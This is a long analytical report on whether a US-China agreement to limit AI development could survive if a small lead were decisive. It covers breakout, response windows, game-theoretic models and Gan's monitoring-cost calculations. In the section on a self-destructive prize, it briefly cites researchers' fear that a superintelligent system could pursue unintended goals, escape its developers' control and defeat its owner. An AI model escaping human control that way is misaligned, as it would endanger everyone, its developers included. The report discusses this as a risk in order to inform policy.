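# Can an AI agreement hold if a small lead would be decisive? Secret projects, withdrawal and the historical record

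## The problem: a prize that might end the competition

The United States and China have the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and researchers have proposed that the two governments agree to limit what they build. This would be a form of arms control. Each side would hold back only if the other did, and each would want a way to check. Rival states have made such agreements about nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons, with mixed results.

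AI may be a harder case. Some people who expect very powerful systems also expect that a lead of a few months could settle the rivalry permanently. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements rest partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. If an AI race might leave one side with a lasting monopoly, rivals may have no comparable reason for restraint.

Suppose that the United States and China agree not to train any system that can carry out AI research without human direction, and that inspectors from each country visit the other's largest data centres. Both governments keep their engineers, their chips and everything they have learned so far. Both also believe that about six more months of work would give one of them a system with which it could dictate terms to the other from then on. Each has a reason to continue in secret to gain that power. Even a government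 with no wish to dominate anybody has a reason to continue, because the other might do so first and it may then be unable to catch up. Why would either of them keep the agreement, or sign it at all?

People who discuss AI policy often hold both ideas at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a US-China race in its scenario *AI 2027* and in July 2026 recommended a US-China agreement, Plan A. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

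### Decisive advantage, breakout and the response window

The Trump administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI of any kind. The White House said Xi had accepted the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar definition, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

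The same book made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard phrase. Bostrom used it to mean a technological and general superiority so great that whoever held it could take complete control of the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a more recent definition, in which the holder can get its way by every means of power and can also keep that position indefinitely. Both the size of the advantage and its duration matter for the puzzle. A country that expected its lead to vanish after a year would still have some reason to cheat, but it would then have to live with a rival that had caught up and remembered the cheating.

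Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for it. Superintelligence would have to produce a very sudden jump in military capability, because a gradual improvement would give other states time to start their own projects and roughly keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Patell and Guest call the capabilities speculative and doubt that the technical conditions would all hold, but they add that foreign governments might be extremely worried anyway. A government that believes in a decisive advantage has the same motive to cheat whether or not it is right, so the problem remains even for a sceptic.

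A breakout is when a party to an agreement moves, secretly or openly, to gain the forbidden capability before the others can respond. The word comes from nuclear arms control, where "breakout time" means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The US government defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran partly by arguing that it lengthened this time from two or three months to about a year, which would let other countries notice and react.

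For AI the more useful quantity is the response window, which is the time between the start of a breakout and the point after which a response no longer restores the balance. In an invented example, a secret project needs six months to reach a decisive lead. The other side notices after four months and needs three more to restart its own programme and draw level. Its response comes a month too late, even though its inspectors caught the cheat. If they had noticed after two months, the same response would have succeeded with a month to spare.

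An agreement is hardest to enforce when it is most valuable. If AI capabilities jump, a secret project may win everything, and the window may be very short. If they rise slowly, the window is long, but a secret project is unlikely to win anything decisive.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start from compute because it is the visible part of the work. Daley describes a large training cluster as an industrial installation that holds thousands of advanced chips, draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. A more efficient training method, by contrast, can be kept in a file or in somebody's head.

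### Three ways an agreement can go wrong

Arguments about whether an AI agreement would hold often slide between three quite different events.

Many violations would change little. A company might train a model somewhat above the permitted size, fail to declare it, and gain a few weeks on a commercial competitor. This might damage relations between the two governments, but it would leave the balance of power about where it was. Cheating that produces a decisive lead is much harder. The cheater has to hide enough compute and enough skilled people for long enough, the hidden work has to succeed, and the result has to be as valuable as the cheater hoped. A government could also withdraw openly, announcing that it is leaving and resuming work in full view. The other side would learn of this at once, but the government that leaves would have chosen the date and may have spent months preparing.

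Evidence about one of these events is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, while party to a treaty that banned such weapons. This is strong evidence that a state can cheat on a large scale for years, but much weaker evidence that it can win a rivalry by doing so. Similarly, a government that announces it is leaving a treaty reveals something about its interests but almost nothing about whether the inspectors were effective.

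### Detection, timing and the wish to stay

An agreement also holds only if the parties detect any breach, a response comes in time, and the parties still prefer to stay.

Daley works through a model agreement that makes the first two easier to see. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and would allow monitoring of it. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other information, and would ask for access when the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, but it would not cap anything.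 Daley regards this as a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but still a useful one.

Even detection is partly a political matter. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither, as Daley notes, came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement would face the same argument over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. It would also have a weakness with no real equivalent in the test ban. Training methods improve, so a run that stays below the agreed amount of computation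 may later produce the capability that the threshold was meant to prevent, and even perfect inspections would find no breach.

Daley says that if inspectors find a forbidden run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, they have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and graduated penalties such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market. Those penalties look adequate for a company that gained a few weeks, but too weak for a state that expects to dominate its rivals within months, since it would hardly worry about its exports. If there were a real breakout, the other side would have to remove the lead itself, either by catching up or by stopping the project.

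An agreement can pass both of those tests and still collapse because one party no longer wants it. Daley's bargain appeals to governments that expect to keep developing AI and do not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. He concedes that if a large enough lead is decisive, the side that is behind may welcome warning, but the leader has little reason to provide it. A state's aims can also change after it signs. Patell and Guest observe that this happens when new people take office or the same people change their minds, so a sincere promise today is limited evidence of what the country will want once overwhelming power is within reach.

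The tests also affect each other. A government that comes to believe its response to cheating would arrive too late has a reason to leave before anyone has cheated. Weak inspection can therefore end an agreement even when both parties are complying.

### Where the US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding limit on AI development. They have a dialogue, an agreed channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions, which the American side has described in spoken remarks. None of these restricts what either country may train, how much compute it may use or how capable its systems may become.

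American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. More than two years passed after Geneva without another official round. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates the revival to May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

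A first session followed in September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the dialogue's next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that Beijing's keeps the word "AI". In both, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

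In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was a little more specific. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the incident channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session in November.

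Trump and Xi did meet that month, on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without it. No written statement from the meeting contains this commitment, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. In the vaguer Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. For example, would a commander have to confirm each strike, or only approve the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*? Even a precise answer would govern only how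 armies use AI, not how it is developed.

Trump's statements about regulation in general have differed within days. Frudd reported that he told Fox News after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent has been more consistent. He treats the military understanding as separate from the race, in which he says the United States must stay ahead.

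The existing limits are national. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote Chinese use of certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. These rules may slow China down, but China has not agreed to them and the United States has accepted no limit in return. Washington also has an accord with its own AI companies, but China is not a party to it. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the business is import duties and the tariff truce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

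## Strategic theory: why a decisive prize weakens ordinary cooperation

Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet promised to give up anything important in AI, so neither has had much to cheat on. A real limit on development would create what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each government could gain by breaking the limit while the other kept to it. Rivals can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but the well-known explanation of how they do so depends on their meeting again, which is a problem if one successful breakout would settle the contest for good.

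### Cooperation between rivals who meet again

A country that has signed an agreement can hold back or advance, and so can its rival. The country's payoff is T if it breaks out successfully while the rival holds back, C if both hold back, R if both race, and S if it holds back while the rival advances. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. The numbers below are invented.

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
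|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| Country advances | T = 5 | R = 1 |

The country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival advances. If both governments reason this way and choose only once, each gets 1 when each could have had 3. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same structure, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, to describe how advocates of an AI race see the world. They reject that view, and they warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order.

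If the same choice comes up every year, cheating has a price later. Suppose each government holds back until the other cheats, and then races forever. The discount factor, written δ, measures how much a government values next year's payoff compared with this year's. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 now. Holding back forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and R in every later year, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

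δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A government keeps the agreement if it values next year at least half as much as this one. Most governments are presumably more patient than that, so the ordinary theory is fairly encouraging.

### When one success ends the game

The punishment in that calculation works only if the victim can still carry it out. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), a standard work on why states fight, illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting every day for years would not solve the problem, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate.

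A small change to the payoffs shows what this does to an AI agreement. The calculation is an original and much simplified one, and does not come from the literature. Suppose that a breakout succeeds with probability q, and that the cheat then receives T every year forever. If it fails, both countries race forever and the cheat receives R every year. On average the breakout is worth qT + (1 − q)R a year, compared with C for holding back. Holding back is at least as good when

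q ≤ (C − R)/(T − R).

The same numbers again give a limit of 0.5, but this is a coincidence. The limit no longer depends on the discount factor because every outcome now lasts forever, so a patient government and an impatient one make the same choice. In the repeated game, patience protected the agreement because a patient government did not want to lose years of cooperation for one good year, whereas a permanent breakout offers it a good year every year.

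The agreement therefore depends on making a breakout likely to fail. Sanctions help a little, but a party that cheats successfully can ignore them. If they cut the payoff from failed cheating from 1 to 0, the limit on q rises from 50% to 60%. The size of the prize has a larger effect. If T were 21 instead of 5, any chance of success above 10% would make cheating tempting. In the repeated game, punishment would still deter cheating if inspectors reported a violation a year late, but here they have to report it early in the response window.

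This calculation treats q as fixed and known to everyone. In practice, q could rise as training methods improve and the response window shrinks, so an agreement that was safe when signed might not stay safe.

### Sudden shifts of power

Fearon argues that because war is destructive, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may not reach it. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also have a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good settlement but neither can trust the other to keep it. An AI agreement that either party could profitably break is mainly a commitment problem.

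Fearon describes two versions of the commitment problem that bear on a breakout. In one, a country is much more likely to win if it attacks first than if it waits. Suppose its chance is 70% if it strikes first and 30% if it is struck. If the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what they are fighting over, are less than that gap of 40 points, no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing. In the other version, a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the declining state attacks while it still can. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. A government whose rival was close to a decisive strategic advantage would have the same fear.

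*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind both versions. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared once each side has what it could secure by fighting. For very patient states in the preventive case, the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If the rising state's chance is about to go from 50% to 95%, the declining state does better to fight unless war would destroy more than about 31% of what is at stake. Nuclear war would presumably destroy more than that, but an attack on a few data centres might not.

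Powell's analysis of first strikes applies most closely to an AI agreement. A state that keeps talking gives its rival a chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Similarly, a government that complies with an AI agreement for another month gives its rival another month to break out.

Several of the assumptions fit the United States and China. No world government can enforce a promise between them. Each could try to use force, or a breakout, to lock in a better position. That would lower their combined payoff, which in the example is 5 (T plus S) instead of the 6 they get from mutual restraint. The balance of power could also change quickly if AI capabilities did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument directly and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

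These models assume complete information, meaning that each side knows the other's strength and aims. That assumption fits an AI rivalry badly, because neither side would know how far a secret project had got or whether the prize was real. A government might break out because it put q at 70% when the true figure was 20%. It also could not easily correct a rival's mistake. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Fearon recounts that the Japanese had better information, but the Russians would not have believed unsupported claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it. A government with an advanced secret project would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

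In Fearon's model of preventive war, power shifts for reasons neither government chooses, such as economic growth. An AI breakout is a government's choice, and the agreement forbids it. This leaves more room for a bargain, because if both sides can promise not to become dominant, neither has to promise to use its power with restraint afterward. Each side can rely on the other's promise only as far as it can check that the promise is being kept.

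Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often make peace impossible. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer workable settlements and so make other causes of war worse. If the same applies to AI, a decisive prize would make an agreement fragile and more vulnerable to misjudgement, but would not rule it out.

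### A prize that might destroy the winner

The argument so far assumes that a cheat who succeeds wins. But many AI researchers fear that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and escape their control. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty he drafted with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher (2025) argues that this makes superintelligence unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage over enemies. He calls superintelligence "self-destructive" because one with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else.

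If catastrophe is worth zero and a successful breakout carries a 40% risk of it, the value of a successful breakout, T, falls from 5 to 3, which is no better than mutual restraint. Breaking out then offers no gain, even if the inspectors have no chance of stopping the project. A 20% risk lowers T to 4 and raises the highest probability of a successful breakout that the agreement can tolerate from 50% to 67%.

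These figures depend on how a government values the outcomes. Catastrophe is valued at zero, the same as S in the table, so this government considers it no worse than submission to its rival. A government that valued catastrophe at minus 5 would stop being tempted once the risk reached 20%. If it instead kept catastrophe at zero but valued the prize at 21, it would be tempted until the risk reached 86%.

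Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if the owner lost control of it. The very rapid improvement that would make it decisive would also leave little time to learn how to control it. They also warn of war with a frightened rival and of whoever runs the system gaining unchecked power at home. They conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma" in which C is greater than T. Each country would rather hold back, and would race only because it expected the other to.

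This situation is much better than a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, and Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to solve one by talking if coordination were their only problem. Secrecy makes coordination harder. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60%, so that T is only 2. A government that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cheating already still does better by advancing, because if the rival is cheating, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Both governments could sincerely prefer the agreement and both break it, so inspections would still be necessary.

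A more basic objection came up in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that recommends Plan A. One participant argued that if the two governments were afraid enough of AI to sign such an agreement, neither would want a covert project. Another replied that fear would only make them set a lower limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by exceeding it.

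An invented example supports the reply. Suppose each step in AI capability is worth 4 to a country whatever its rival has, and another 2 if it puts the country ahead. The danger of each further step equals the level already reached. Together the two countries would stop at level 4, where the danger of another step equals its benefit, but either of them, acting alone, would want to go on to level 6. If both now decide that AI is twice as dangerous, they lower the agreed limit to 2, but each is still tempted to exceed it by going to 3.

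The objection shows that a frightened government would still gain from some cheating, but this cheating might bring only a modest and temporary lead, and the ordinary threat of later retaliation can deter that kind. Scher's argument concerns superintelligence, which may be so dangerous that nobody sane would pursue it secretly. But nobody knows where that level of danger begins. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. A cautious government would brake early, but a more confident one might think it could drive a little further than its rival and stop in time.

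Another participant replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. That may be true, but it is a reason for the agreement to hold that doesn't depend on the danger of AI. The discussion also showed that a government must be much more convinced of that danger to refuse a superintelligence alone than to join an agreement against it. In the numbers used here, a government with no fear of catastrophe would still sign, because 3 is better than 1, but it would need to see a 40% risk of catastrophe before it refused a breakout that was certain to succeed.

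Governments are unlikely to agree on that risk. If one puts it at 60% and the other at 10%, the second still values a breakout at 4.5 and is tempted whenever q is above 57%. The first government cannot check what its rival believes, and may have to assume that the rival sees little risk. Beliefs about the risk also change. One purpose of Scher's treaty is to gain time for research on making AI safe. If that research went well, a breakout would become less risky, and so tempting again, while the agreement was still in force.

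The people who decide may not face the same risks as their country. Powell shows that a faction in power can prefer a wasteful war to a settlement if winning improves its chances of staying in office. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence to confer domestic power, so a leader who feared losing office might accept a gamble that would be foolish for the nation.

Scher concedes that the United States and China might each divert some chips and top scientists to a secret project before inspectors arrived. Besides fear, his proposed treaty relies on inspections on request and sanctions, and on destroying AI infrastructure as a last resort.

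### The threat of sabotage

That last resort could be the main deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project. They might begin with a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to damage. A rival would have a reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed or to run out of control.

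In the calculation above, sabotage lowers q. If a breakout would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, rivals could bring q down to the limit of 50% by stopping 37.5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Sabotage may also be quicker than catching up, so rivals could detect a breakout later and still respond in time. To keep the threat of sabotage stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The threat is much weaker against a project that rivals haven't found.

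The main objection is that the victim might not dare to carry out the threat. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to a similar part of Plan A, in which the parties could destroy each other's compute. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, the United States would not destroy China's data centres, because China would then destroy American ones. Fear of retaliation would therefore protect a party that cheated, when the agreement needs it to deter cheating.

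The objection applies equally to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but its strength depends on how desperate the victim is. Suppose an exchange of attacks on data centres would leave each country with 0.3, which is worse than a race but better than submission. A victim that does not attack gets 0 if the breakout succeeds and 1 if it fails, so attacking is worthwhile only if the breakout is more than 70% likely to succeed. Cheating was already attractive at 50%, so between 50% and 70% a government could gain by breaking out and its rival would do better not to stop it by force.

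The threat of sabotage becomes believable above 70%, so it is most credible against the breakouts that would matter most. But the threatened state would need good evidence, and early evidence is likely to be ambiguous. It might be too late if it waited until it was sure, but acting sooner would risk attacking a nuclear power that was keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman think a government might take such a risk, hoping to keep the war limited, and count this among the reasons not to race at all.

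### When a lead can be made up

Ordinary cooperation comes back if the prize does not last. Suppose a breakout is certain to succeed, but the rival catches up after n years and both then race forever. By the same reasoning as in the first calculation, holding back is at least as good when

δⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The length of lead that an agreement can survive again depends on the parties' patience. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement survives if cheating would gain a lead of at most six years. With a prize of 21 a year, that limit falls to one year. These payoffs are invented and can't be used to estimate how long a real lead would last, but they show that a temporary lead can break an agreement if it is valuable enough while it lasts.

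The speed of change matters too. Powell discusses a model in which each concession makes the other side stronger and so leads to further demands. The two sides never fight as long as small concessions produce small changes in power, because at every step the weakening state does no better by fighting than by conceding a little more. A sudden jump in power can lead to war. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a jump of 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make fighting certain between very patient states. An agreement on AI would likewise be safer if progress were gradual.

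States can also make a lead less decisive. A rising power may have reason to give away part of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. Fearon finds this practice in classical European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals compensating gains. In AI, the leader might similarly share new methods or access to its most capable systems. This would work only if it shared them before it was strong enough to refuse.

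Daley's model agreement assumes that the prize is not decisive and that a sudden emergency build-up would cost more than either side could gain by concealment. He does not try to prove that these assumptions hold for the United States and China, and he says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. He also notes that if one government later came to believe the next advance would be decisive, disclosure that had been reassuring could become destabilising. An inspection report showing its rival three months ahead might then lead it to break out of the agreement or attack.

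## A calculated model: how long an agreement can deter a breakout

How early inspectors must catch a breakout depends on how long the cheat needs to take the lead, and that time can change while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a mutual pause in AI development and finds that it becomes easier to break the longer it lasts, even if neither side cheats and the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's main example, the two rivals can deter a breakout for about 19 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter one would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

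The paper is a new preprint whose only author is Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and other researchers have had little time to test the work. Most of the numbers are illustrations, as Gan acknowledges. The numbers are useful mainly for showing which assumptions an agreement depends on, and how heavily.

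### Why a later breakout needs less time

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine learning engineering, a milestone that forecasters call the Automated Coder. At 1, AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The model's account of AI progress comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026).

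The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, by picking up methods that the leader has already found. Its own research adds a certain amount of capability each month. Diffusion closes a certain share of whatever gap remains, so it is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws near. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer to catch up than the lead alone would suggest. In a simple version, where own research adds a constant amount a each month, diffusion closes a share b of the gap, and the gap is G when the leader stops,

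catch-up time = ln(1 + bG/a) / b.

If a follower stayed six months behind a leader, then took 12 months to catch up once the leader stopped advancing, the formula implies that about 80% of the follower's earlier progress came from diffusion. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates as AI improves, the share is 81%.

The model's starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The 12-month catch-up time is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates how it shrinks.

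During the pause, both countries stop capabilities research but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed at a given level of capability doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after two years starts at the same capability level as one that breaks out on the first day, but its research is four times as fast. A follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months if it breaks out at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Over two years, catch-up time falls less than fourfold because diffusion, which accounts for most of the early catch-up, does not depend on compute.

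Inspectors who compared the two countries' best models would see no change during this time. A rule that inspectors must find any breakout within ten months would be enough at the start, but a follower that broke out a year later would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

The gap stays fixed in the model because each country also promises not to adopt methods that would improve its systems. This assumption probably makes the agreement look safer than it would be. The follower's engineers could study the leader's methods without using them, and after two years they might close much of the gap almost as soon as they broke out.

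### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs, T, C, R and S, but it calculates them from explicit assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and full control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe eliminates the value of both survival and control, but these deductions still apply.

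| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its breakout succeeds (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both hold back (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both governments pay in advance for a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times per month that inspectors would find a secret project if there were one. With m at 0.1, they would need ten months on average. The chance that they have still found nothing after w months is e^(−mw), where w is the response window. If they find the project within the window, the other country restarts its own programme and both race, so the cheat gets R. If they don't, the cheat gets T. Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

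e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which is the same as

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. It depends only on the payoffs, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319, so inspectors must take no more than about 31 months on average to find a secret project.

This speed of detection is just enough to deter a breakout, even though inspectors would find only 32% of breakouts within the window and the other 68% would succeed. A government that holds back already has 2.5. A successful breakout would bring it 0.7 more, while one that inspectors caught in time would leave it with 1.5 less. At a 68% chance of success, breaking out is therefore worth about the same on average as holding back (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5), and a government would need better odds to gain by cheating. The same limit on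 the chance of success applies to any permanent breakout, and Gan's formula converts it into a speed of detection.

A government might not find this very reassuring. The rival's leaders may value control more than the table assumes, or they may miscalculate, and if they broke out anyway, they would probably succeed. To limit the chance of success to 10%, the parties would need about six times as much monitoring.

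### How much monitoring the parties will buy

Neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. If each unit of monitoring costs η (eta), a government signs only if C − ηm is at least R, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, which limits monitoring to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterring a breakout at the start of the pause requires 0.0319, so an agreement is possible, but monitoring already uses up 57% of what each country gains by cooperating.

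The two conditions can both hold only while

w ≥ ηξ/(C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months.

This is the critical window, the shortest response window at which both parties still gain from paying for enough monitoring. The follower's catch-up time drops below it at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
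| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0. At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. In this example, even if the parties spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51% of the time.

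The figure of 27 has no empirical basis, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the figure is halved, the critical window is 3.45 months and the agreement can hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36, after which the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up. If it is doubled, the critical window is almost 14 months and the agreement cannot start.

The speed of the response matters nearly as much. These figures assume that the leader restarts as soon as inspectors report a breakout. A one-month delay brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it to 10.9. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one way such a delay could arise. If an agreement relies on restrictions built into the chips, a country that has secretly prepared to get round them can start at once, while its rival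 may still have to find out how to unlock its own chips. An agreement that only verifies what each side does is easier to leave suddenly, but the other side can also respond at once. In Gan's terms, a verification-only agreement has the longer response window.

### When a lead of a few months is decisive

In the main example, a follower's breakout counts as successful when it passes the level at which the leader stopped. Between two countries that are already equal, this would happen on the first day and no inspector could be quick enough. Gan therefore asks how long a lead the cheat must open before the lead is decisive. The unit is months of full-speed progress from the start of the 18-month period. If a lead of L months is decisive and the breakout starts in month d of the pause, the response window is

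w = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(L/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)].

The 12s appear in the formula because research speed doubles every 12 months. On the first day, the window equals L. If a decisive lead is 12 months and the breakout comes after a year, the window is 12 × log₂(1.5), or about seven months, because research is by then twice as fast as on the first day.

Gan doesn't cover a two-month lead, but the same formula applies. In the table below, the two-month row and the last column are this report's calculations, and the other figures are Gan's.

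| Decisive lead (months) | Window at the start | Window at month 12 | Window at month 24 | Agreement can hold until, at η = 27 | Highest η at which it can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | never starts | 7.8 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | never starts | 23.5 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | month 5.7 | 35.2 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | month 12.4 | 47.0 |
| 18 | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 | month 22.8 | 70.5 |

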